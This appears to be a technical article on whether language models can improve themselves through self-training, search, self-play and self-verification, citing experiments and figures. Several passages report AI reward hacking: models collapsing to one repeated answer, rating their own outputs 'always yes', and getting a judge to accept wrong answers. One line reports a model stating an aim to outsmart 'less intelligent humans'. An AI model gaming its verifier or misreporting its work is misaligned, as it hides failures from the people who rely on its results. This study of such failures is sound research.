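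| Source of training signal | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority vote | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Answer key | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote as reward | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Solutions from a stronger model | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |
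| No training | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, distillation improved between 8 and 11 per run, and self-training improved between 0 and 2. To test whether this was a side effect of distillation's larger overall gain, Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each method's average improvement. Distillation still had an extra effect on these rarely solved problems, raising the odds of a correct answer almost seven times as much as training on the answer key did.

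Distillation may have worked even better than the table shows. The student model learned to write long solutions like its teacher's, and by the end, more than a third of its answers ran into the length limit and were counted as wrong. This problem was worse in the run that used the majority vote as a reward, where the model began to repeat itself endlessly, so those results are also a minimum.

For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the evidence is inconclusive. Distillation improved the model's results on five of them across its runs and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The experiment shows that a stronger teacher helps far more than self-training with problems at the edge of a model's ability, but it leaves open whether self-training can ever teach a model to solve problems beyond its ability.

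The researchers also looked for problems that the model got worse at solving after training. They used 1,163 competition problems that the untrained model solved about half the time, and counted a problem as lost if the model went from solving it at least half the time to less than about 41% of the time. Training on the answer key raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 60.6%, with 149 problems gained and 106 lost. Training on the majority vote gained 145 and lost 88. Between comparable sets of evaluations of the untrained model, chance alone typically produced 10 gains and 8 losses.

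More than half of the losses were larger than any change seen in the untrained model, so they were not just small movements across a threshold. But a problem counts as lost if the model solves it less often, even if it can still solve it. Xu and colleagues chose the problems because their solve rates could easily rise or fall, so the numbers overstate how much a model would lose on an ordinary mix of problems.

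These were short runs that adjusted a small set of added weights in one model. Xu and colleagues explicitly claim only that this kind of training did not expand the model's abilities, not that self-training can't. They also cite Strozzi (2026), who worked in a small specialised programming language with a free verifier and again found that the base model overtook the self-trained one at large k.

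### What would count as a new ability?

A model that fails k times in a row may still be able to solve the problem. The usual 95% upper bound on its true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/k), or roughly 3/k. After 128 failures, the rate could be as high as 2.3%, and after 1,024 failures it could still be 0.29%. Yue and colleagues also sampled each token only from the likeliest ones that together made up 95% of the probability, so their test could not produce a solution that needed a token outside that set, even though the model gave that solution some probability.

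However, a model does not already have every ability to which it gives some probability. Saying that a base model "could already do it" is informative only if it could do it within a number of attempts that someone might actually make. Yue and colleagues note that even drawing tokens completely at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Similarly, a Go player who chooses at random among 200 legal moves each turn has a chance of about 1 in 10^230 of making any particular sequence of 100 moves, including a world champion's. Yet nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero's untrained network could already play like a champion and that self-play merely brought this out.

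Sharpening can also produce what looks very much like a new ability. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It then solves the whole problem in about 0.08% of attempts and has a 90% chance of failing 128 times in a row. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it solves the problem 36% of the time. The model could already do each step, but for practical purposes, solving the whole problem is a new ability. Measuring pass@k on whole problems doesn't show whether this happened or the model learned a technique it had never used. Researchers would have to test the steps separately, before and after training.

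A convincing demonstration that the loop teaches new abilities would need a large set of problems on which the base model fails thousands of times. The trained model would have to solve many of them repeatedly, with valid reasoning, while an untrained copy tested in the same way does not. The problems would have to be absent from the training data, so that the model could not have memorised their answers. Including several hundred never-solved problems would also help, because with only ten, even a teacher as strong as gpt-oss-120b did not produce a statistically clear advantage.

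## How far can search reach, and where do harder problems come from?

A generate-and-verify loop can learn from a correct solution only after the model has produced one, and on a hard problem that may take a very large number of attempts. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of solving it at least once. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts needs about 3,000, and one that succeeds once in a million needs about 3 million. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, 3 million attempts would produce 30 billion tokens for one problem.

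Training can reduce the number of attempts the next search needs. If practice on related problems raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, 29 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. But the model first needs some successes to learn from, so it has to search more efficiently than by repeated guessing or work on problems that are only slightly too hard for it.

### How much a verdict tells the model

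When successes are rare, the model also learns little from each attempt. On average, a pass-or-fail verdict carries

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, and about 0.011 bits when p is 1/1,000. A success at that rate carries about 10 bits, but it happens only once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 verdicts carry almost none.

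The philosopher Toby Ord used this limit to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token of an existing text and is then shown the actual token. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so that is the most the model can learn from each token. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn.

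In reinforcement learning, the model may write an entire solution before it receives a single bit of information. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, which gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that a model writes about a million tokens. He concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning has reduced the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

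Ord does not think this makes reinforcement learning useless, since it has produced superhuman players of particular games. He hypothesizes that its gains are narrower than those of pretraining. Pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, whereas reinforcement learning may mostly improve performance on the tasks that developers chose. He also acknowledges that his figures are upper limits, not measurements of what models learn. A verifier could give partial credit, and one bit about whether a proof works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a hasty online comment.

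DeepSeek-R1-Zero made a large gain on AIME from less than a megabyte of feedback. The verdicts on its 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits. Training may not have needed much information if it mostly made existing abilities more reliable.

Ord's argument also helps explain why distillation did so much better than self-training on problems at the edge of a model's ability. The student can learn something from every token of a stronger model's solution, but from its own solution it learns only that the solution passed verification.

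Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* makes a related estimate from results for OpenAI's reasoning models. It finds that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more computation when the model is in use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. This reply weakens the forecast but does not affect the argument about bits.

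### Using more than a pass or a fail

Independent sampling is like guessing a lock's three-digit code at random each time. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, this takes 1,000 guesses on average. A search that never repeats a guess needs about half as many.

Revision after feedback uses the details of one failure to choose the next attempt. If a three-digit lock showed which digits were wrong, a person could try 000, 111, 222 and so on, keep each correct digit, and open it in at most ten guesses. A coding model does something similar when it sees which test failed and rewrites that part of its program. But the feedback has to be accurate, and GPT-4's criticism of its own answers often wasn't.

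Tree search evaluates partial solutions. If a three-digit lock clicked each time the next digit was right, a person could open it in at most 30 tries. AlphaGo Zero had no such signal, so it relied on its network's estimate of who was ahead. For proofs, the proof checker Lean provides a partial signal by rejecting illegal steps. But a legal step may not help complete the proof, so the system has to learn to estimate which steps bring it closer. If its estimates are poor, it may abandon the right path early.

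Evolutionary search keeps a set of complete candidates, changes the better ones, and discards those that score badly. Suppose the lock displayed only the number of correct digits. A person who began with three wrong digits could change one digit at random, undo the change if the score fell, and repeat. Opening the lock this way would take about 50 changes on average.

Evolutionary search needs a score that improves gradually. The hexagon-packing problem that AlphaEvolve worked on has such a score, but a proof that is either valid or invalid does not. The search can also get stuck on a candidate that every small change makes worse, and keeping a varied collection of candidates reduces that risk.

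Each of these methods needs fewer attempts because it gets more information from the verifier. They also rely more on the verifier, and a stronger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that it accepts.

### Faster search and wider reach

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how much feedback can speed up a search and examined what feedback leaves unchanged. Lu used explicit search procedures rather than a neural model to repair small logic programs, which made it possible to count every program the search could reach.

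In the larger version, each program took eight true-or-false inputs and combined them in pairs, like the rounds of a knockout tournament, through seven gates. Each gate could be AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one of its two inputs is true), which gives 3^7 = 2,187 possible programs. The search started from the program with AND at every gate and had to find the one that matched a hidden table of correct outputs.

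A blind search through 2,187 programs submitted them one at a time and needed 1,094 verifier calls on average to find the right one. A guided search received a counterexample after each failure, consisting of an input the candidate got wrong and the correct output. It then skipped any candidate that was wrong on an earlier counterexample, and needed 10.42 calls on average. Identifying one program out of 2,187 takes about 11 bits of information, so the guided search gained about one bit per call, and the blind search about a hundredth of a bit.

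Total computation fell by much less. The guided search still had to go through the same candidates and compare them with its stored counterexamples, which Lu's figures do not count as verifier calls. Counterexamples are therefore most valuable when each verdict is expensive, as it would be with a laboratory experiment.

The counterexamples did not change which targets the search could reach. With enough time, both searches found all 2,187. The set of reachable targets changed only when Lu permitted new edits. A search limited to altering the four gates that read the inputs directly could reach only 81 targets, whatever its method.

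One of the excluded targets is true when the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. If the final gate has to remain AND, the program outputs true only when both of its halves do. When the last four inputs are all false, no arrangement of AND, OR and XOR gates can produce true from them. The program then wrongly outputs false even if the first four inputs are all true.

Permitting more edits also made the search harder. Blind search rose from 41 calls to 1,094, and guided search from 5.56 to 10.42. With a fixed number of calls, a system permitted more edits could therefore solve fewer problems.

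Language models rarely face such a sharp boundary, because they give some probability to almost any text. The closest equivalents are limits on the length of an answer, the tools a model can use and the files a coding agent can edit. If a bug is in a file the agent can't change, more sampling won't fix it. When an updated agent scores higher on a test, we can't tell from the score alone whether it searches better or can now reach new solutions.

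### The price of search on open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an idea of what search costs with a current model. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the questions Paul Erdős posed, selected 68 open conjectures he considered especially interesting and difficult. Five models each made one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. To succeed, a model had to write a proof or disproof that passed verification in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

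Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different setups. Across all its attempts, Astra solved 5 of the 68, at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for its benchmark run. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report how often it succeeded on each conjecture:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| No. 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
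| No. 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

The 14 successes cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went to attempts that produced no proof. Astra solved two of the conjectures every time, and more attempts clearly helped with the next three. It is hard to tell how much further sampling would help with the other 56. Astra attempted each between two and five times, and after three failures the true success rate could still be as high as 63%. If all 56 were equally hard, however, their 172 combined failures would put the shared success rate below about 2%.

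The official score of 3% is somewhat strict. Astra also disproved conjecture 1 during the benchmark run, but Adamczewski and Bloom left it out because the attempt cost $405 at Astra's actual prices. Requiring a Lean proof may also hide some mathematical ability. When an OpenAI model resolved a different Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

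Progress on Erdős problems has been fast. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that AI attempts at them succeeded only 1–2% of the time, mostly on easier ones. By 29 October, Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed solutions to 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them from OpenAI's October release. That is 12 more than Astra had found in all its earlier attempts. A better model can probably solve problems that more sampling from an older one does not, although the two efforts may also have differed in method and computation.

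### Problems of the right difficulty

Astra did not train on the proofs it found, so solving one conjecture did not make it better at the next. A loop that does train on its successes needs a supply of problems the model sometimes solves.

A model learns nothing about correctness from GRPO when its answers to a problem all pass or all fail. If each answer has probability p of passing, the chance that 16 answers include at least one pass and one fail is 1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16. This is over 99.9% when the model is right half the time, but only 15% when it is right 99% of the time and 1.6% when it is right once in 1,000. As the model improves, it always solves more of its problems, until the only ones left are too hard to learn from.

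People can write new problems, and AlphaProof generates variants of a problem that a person has chosen. Three other systems train a model to propose problems near the limit of its ability. These systems reward difficulty in similar ways but get their answers from different sources.

### Absolute Zero and answers from Python

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves programming puzzles. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The solver then has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python checks the answer, so the model can pose a puzzle without first solving it.

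Before accepting a puzzle, the system checks that the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output twice. The solver then attempts it several times. If its average success rate is s, the proposer receives a reward of

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The proposer receives a reward of 0.875 for a puzzle that the solver gets right one time in eight, and no reward for one that it always or never solves. The system shows the proposer some of its earlier puzzles and asks it for a different one. The researchers provided only one starting example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

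Zhao and colleagues raised a 7-billion-weight coding model's combined average on programming and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its maths score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. The final average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected, but the other model had started from a general-purpose base model. When Zhao and colleagues used the same base model, theirs scored 46.8 and the other 48.6, so the choice of starting model explains at least part of the lead.

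Larger models gained more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. On tests that resembled the training puzzles, the smallest model appeared to level off after about 200 training steps. The other two kept improving, and the published runs do not show where they would level off.

The reward for difficulty had a fairly small effect. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer untrained, the general-purpose model scored 45.4, which was 1.4 points lower than when both were trained. Removing the earlier puzzles from the proposer's prompt lowered the score by 3 points, and training only on predicting outputs lowered it by 3.5. In this experiment, a varied supply of puzzles with reliable answers seems to have mattered more than learning to set them at the right difficulty.

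The "zero data" in the paper's title refers only to the self-training loop, since the base models had already learned from human text and code. Letting a model choose its own problems also gives people less control over what it learns. Zhao and colleagues found that a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim of outsmarting other machines and "less intelligent humans". They concluded that such systems still need oversight.

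### R-Zero and answers by majority vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed Python too. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, whether or not it is right. If a share q of the answers agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

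1 − 2|q − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains to match the labels.

With Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the average maths score rose by about 7 points over three rounds (the paper's figures range from 6.5 to 7.4). Training the Challenger, which proposes the questions, clearly helped. In one set of results, the full method raised the score from 42.6 to 49.9, while questions from an untrained Challenger raised it to only 45.0.

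The improvement did not last. The table shows results for the 4-billion-weight model over four rounds and for a version in which a single model played both roles. Another model, Gemini, judged whether the labels were right.

| Round | Two models: maths score | Two models: correct labels | One model: maths score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
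| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

In a separate check with GPT-4o as the judge, label accuracy fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds. The questions had become harder, so the majority was wrong more often. The Challenger's reward contributes to this problem. When the Solver's answers split evenly, the Challenger earns the same reward whether the question is hard but fair, the question is ambiguous, or the most common answer is wrong.

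Wrong labels are probably not the only cause of the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to get worse when about 71% of its labels were still correct, while the 4-billion-weight model was still improving at 49%. Huang, Yu and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data may also have made the models less varied or amplified their biases. By GPT-4o's judgement, 63% of the third round's majority-vote labels were right, compared with about half or fewer of the individual answers from any version of the Solver. A majority vote can therefore still provide a useful signal when many labels are wrong, but its advantage may not be enough to keep the loop stable.

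Later work has tried to stabilize the loop with outside help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human-written examples and adds human-written problems of medium difficulty to the Solver's training.

### Self-play with a proof checker

The Self-play Theorem Prover, which Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma of Stanford introduced in 2025, avoids wrong labels by working with formal proofs. One model acts as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer takes an existing theorem and writes a related statement, and the prover attempts several proofs, which Lean checks. The conjecturer then trains on statements that the prover proved only occasionally, so its conjectures should become harder as the prover improves.

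Dong and Ma designed their system to overcome a plateau in ordinary expert iteration, where a prover works through a fixed set of statements and soon stops finding new proofs. Their system proved about twice as many statements in one large Lean collection as expert iteration had, though more than two-thirds of the collection remained unproved. It still relied on human mathematics, because its conjectures started from existing theorems.

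Lean can keep the labels correct however hard the conjectures become, but it does not measure whether a conjecture is worth proving. A statement may be hard only because it is long and cluttered. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to models that use tools to examine images, similarly criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring how confused the solver is rather than whether solving the problem would make the model better at using tools. Adamczewski and Bloom note that in much of research mathematics, finding the right question is harder than answering it. None of these three systems is rewarded for finding the right question, beyond setting problems of the right difficulty.

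## What happens when the model is its only verifier?

R-Zero's majority-vote labels became less accurate as its questions got harder, and no outside check corrected them. In a closed loop, the model receives problems but no outside answers, tests or judgements, so any evidence about which answers are right must come from the model itself.

### Turning a model's own signals into rewards

R-Zero used the simplest signal, agreement. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the model's most common answer and 0 if it doesn't. If 30 of 64 attempts at an equation end in x = 7 and no other answer is as common, those 30 earn the reward even if x = 7 is wrong.

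*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, INTUITOR, which uses the model's certainty about its own output as the reward. This method doesn't require a short final answer that a program can count.

A model can also read an answer and write a judgement of it. Self-Rewarding Language Models, a method from Meta, turns such judgements into pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

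−log σ( β log [π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] )

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, π is the model in training, π_ref is a fixed reference model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The judgement doesn't appear in the formula as a number, but it decides which answer is y_w and which is y_l. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, credit Meta's method with significant gains on benchmarks.

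In critique followed by revision, the model explains what is wrong with an answer and then rewrites it. If it judges the original incorrect and the revision correct, the two form a preference pair for DPO.

### Majority voting on unanswered test questions

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, used majority voting to train models on a test's questions without the answer key. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers, a program identified the most common answer, and the model trained on 32 of the 64 with GRPO. The researchers then measured accuracy on the same questions.

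The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The MATH-500 result was close to that of training on the test's true answers. One of DeepSeek's reasoning models, which had already been through expensive training, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

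Some of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers rather than from getting better at mathematics. A smaller model with 1.5 billion weights originally solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, and its answers averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71.2% of them in an average of 624 tokens. Before training, it had probably often rambled without reaching a usable final answer. Its accuracy rose by 16.8 points on the hardest problems, compared with 45.4 on the easiest. In the *Phantom Gains* experiments, where the starting model was stronger, majority-vote training changed accuracy by only a few points.

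Zuo and colleagues also tried to explain why the method works when the majority is often wrong. On AIME, only 37% of the 7B model's first majority votes were right, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. When the label is wrong, a wrong answer that differs from it still correctly gets a reward of 0, which they call a "lucky hit".

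Reward accuracy is a misleading measure here, though. Suppose that 11 of 64 attempts agree on a wrong answer, 3 are right, and the other 50 are wrong in different ways. The 50 scattered answers get no reward, as they should, so 78% of attempts are rewarded correctly. But the only attempts that get a reward are the 11 wrong ones, so training makes the model worse at this problem. The improvement must come mostly from problems where the most common answer is right, and from whatever the model learns there that carries over to the rest.

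Some improvement does seem to carry over. On AMC, another maths competition, the smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. It could not have reached that level just by learning to repeat its original majority answers. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to taking new votes as the model improves, which improves the labels too.

If the majority is wrong, the same process can entrench the mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns the reward and then gains a larger share of the next vote. Taking more samples fixes only some of these errors. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes errors caused by too few samples from errors that would remain with unlimited samples.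 If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong one 35% of the time, the wrong one may win a small vote, but a large enough sample will correct this. If the percentages are reversed, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues note that it is generally impossible to tell that this has happened without outside supervision.

### Learning to agree instead of learning to solve

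*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* ran majority-vote training for longer and on a larger set of problems. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 attempts per problem and tested it on competition problems it had not trained on. When they used the MATH training set or old AIME problems, the model's best accuracy was about twice the base model's and matched that of a model trained on the true answers.

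On DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy at first rose just as quickly as in training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final performance with true answers, and then collapsed. Accuracy also collapsed after longer training on MATH. By the end, the model was writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

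The model had learned the best strategy for maximizing its reward. If 60% of its attempts agree with the majority, its average reward is 0.6, but answering "1" to every problem makes every attempt agree and raises the average to 1. The reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped at the same moment that accuracy fell. Training included a KL penalty, but its strength of 0.001 was evidently too weak to prevent this.

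The collapse did not happen when the researchers trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each problem. Once all 32 attempts agree, they all earn the same reward, so the model has nothing more to learn from them. In a large collection, there are always more problems on which the model's answers differ, and it can earn the reward on all of them by giving the same answer to every problem. This may explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, mostly saw steady gains.

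The researchers found several ways to avoid the collapse:

- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a small set of problems with known answers can show when to stop. The loop is then no longer fully closed.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took all the votes from the original base model before training began. The model could no longer raise its reward by changing the labels, and training remained stable.
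- **Using easier problems.** They kept only the third of DAPO on which the model's answers agreed most, which requires no known answers. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and reached about the level of training on the whole set with true answers.

The fixed labels worked about as well as new votes did at their peak. This counts against the idea that the gains come from the votes getting better.

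### Knights and knaves

Qi and colleagues, mostly at Google, used logic puzzles to measure how much a closed loop loses by not having true labels. Each person in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false, so Ben would be a knight. But then his statement would be true, which would make Ann a knight, a contradiction. Ann is therefore a knight and Ben is a knave. Each extra person doubles the number of possible combinations of knights and knaves.

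In the basic method, the model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. An answer counted as right if at least a set share of its verdicts, usually 60%, were "right", and as wrong if at least that share were "wrong". The program discarded the rest. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on pairs of answers, one counted as right and one as wrong. They used puzzles with two or three people for most of the training and tested the models on puzzles with up to eight. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion weights.

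| Training | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Critique and revision | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles then harder ones | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
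| True labels, easy puzzles then harder ones | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report that a closed loop scores 8 to 13 points lower, but they compare every closed-loop method with the 53.3% from two stages of true labels. Compared at the same stage, the difference is about 6 points after one round and 8.5 after two stages. However, the closed-loop figures come from the best of several settings for how many verdicts had to agree. In the two-stage method, the other settings gave between 40.1% and 43.7%, and developers without any labels would not know which setting to choose.

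Transfer to larger puzzles was weak. The best closed-loop method doubled accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people, but the model still failed almost four in five of them.

A lack of right answers to choose from was probably not the main limit. Before training, the model solved 78.0% of the puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. Three rounds of training barely changed that figure, to 78.8%, but raised pass@1 from 31.0% to 44.1%. The loop was making the model more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve, and a better verifier could have picked out many more of its right answers. Training the model to solve puzzles also made it better at judging answers. In a test on 50 right and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 26 right and 21 wrong ones before training, and 31 right and 9 wrong ones after one round.

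True labels were most useful late in training. When the model trained first on easy puzzles with its own verdicts and then on harder ones with true labels, it reached 53.3%, as good as using true labels throughout. When the true labels came first instead, it reached at most 48.0%. This suggests that if people can label only some of the problems, it is better to label the harder ones.

The strongest closed-loop result came from Gemma 3 12B. One round of its own verdicts raised its accuracy from 47.5% to 51.1%. With repeated critique and revision, accuracy reached 52.8% within a single round, close to the 53.6% from one round of true labels. True labels might achieve more than 53.6%, since two stages of them took the much smaller 4B model to 53.3%.

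Revision helps if it corrects more answers than it spoils. In a sample of 100 answers from the 4B model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones, raising the number of right answers from 59 to 74. For a Gemma model with 1 billion weights, revision corrected about as many answers as it spoiled, and training on the revisions left the model's accuracy at 7.8%. In earlier work on other tasks, GPT-4's revisions mostly made its answers worse.

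Gains were also modest outside these puzzles. The 4B model was trained on its own verdicts for a broad set of reasoning problems, many of which had no answer that a program could check. Its MATH-500 score rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on school maths did not improve.

### Why leniency is easier to learn than skill

The DPO experiments used the model's verdicts to build a fixed set of pairs before each round of training. A model can also judge its answers during training, with the same weights producing both. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instructions with several requirements, such as writing a letter of under 100 words that contains no commas and ends with a question.

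Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each instruction into a checklist. The model in training wrote an answer and then judged whether it met each item. The reward was the share of items that passed, so a letter that passed two of three items would earn 2/3.

Without safeguards, the model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 training steps. The model learned to answer yes to nearly every item on the checklist, which Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

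One problem is that the model brings the same biases to generating solutions and verifying them. It may be most overconfident about the kinds of answers it writes most easily, which are the ones it has to judge.

The other is that the two tasks share weights. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and r(y) the reward it gives that answer. Its expected reward is the sum of π(y)r(y) over all answers, and a small change in the weights changes this by

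Σ r(y) Δπ(y) + Σ π(y) Δr(y)

The first sum grows when the model writes more of the answers it already rates highly, and the second grows when it gives higher ratings to the answers it already writes. Both changes raise the reward, but only the first can improve the answers. The second is easier to learn, because saying yes takes almost no skill, while writing a good letter without commas takes some.

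A separate experiment helps to distinguish the two causes. The researchers used a fixed copy of the original model as the verifier, which shared the model's biases but could not become more lenient. The score barely changed, from 73.89% to 73.83% after 200 steps. The model didn't improve, but it didn't collapse either, so the shared weights were probably the main cause of the collapse.

Dash and colleagues' remedy has three parts. The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy. It also trains as a verifier, both on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, which it labels using its own verdicts. An item counts as met if at least 75% of the verdicts are yes and as not met if at most 37.5% are, and training leaves out the items in between. Finally, when an answer did not pass every item on the checklist, a penalty makes the model less likely to say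 yes to the items in it that received some yes votes.

With all three parts of the remedy and eight verdicts per item, the score rose to 77.0% after 100 steps, about 3 points above the starting model. Using larger separate models as verifiers raised it to 84.2% and 85.0%, but those runs lasted 500 steps rather than 100. The remedy produced a small gain instead of a collapse, but it relied on known labels and checklists from outside the model, so the loop was no longer closed.

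### Judging its own integrals

Integration suits a model that judges itself much better, because checking an answer is mechanical. Finding the integral of x cos x takes some insight, but anyone who knows the rules can differentiate x sin x + cos x and get x cos x.

Simonds and colleagues, at the research company Tufa Labs, had Qwen2.5 7B write 9,000 practice problems based on questions from the MIT Integration Bee, a competition for university students. The model solved them, and a fixed copy of it judged the solutions. The model's score on the competition's 2025 qualifying exam reached 43%, which the researchers describe as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 42%. The exam has only 20 problems, so each of these differences amounts to less than two problems. Still, the result shows that a model can write its own practice problems, solve them and judge its solutions without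 its performance collapsing.

In a preliminary test on simpler integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The solver's initial accuracy was 54%, so roughly 91% of the solutions that passed would have been right. The solver kept improving despite the judge's errors.

The judge's instructions also mattered. The researchers tried four versions in Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. With three of them, the solver eventually learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With the fourth and most explicit, the solver improved by roughly 20%, about as much as it did with a program as the verifier. But the researchers needed that program to find out which instructions worked.

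Progress on the Integration Bee problems eventually levelled off, which Simonds and colleagues attribute to the fixed judge. They suggest letting the judge improve along with the solver. Dash and colleagues' results show the danger of this, at least when the judge and solver share weights.

### Slower progress as the gap narrows

Sun and colleagues model what happens if the solver and verifier do improve together. They write U_s for the model's uncertainty about its ordinary answers and U_v for its uncertainty about the answers it selects as best, so lower values are better. The gap is G = U_s − U_v. It drives both kinds of improvement, at rates α and β:

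dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE, with E ≈ kG − b

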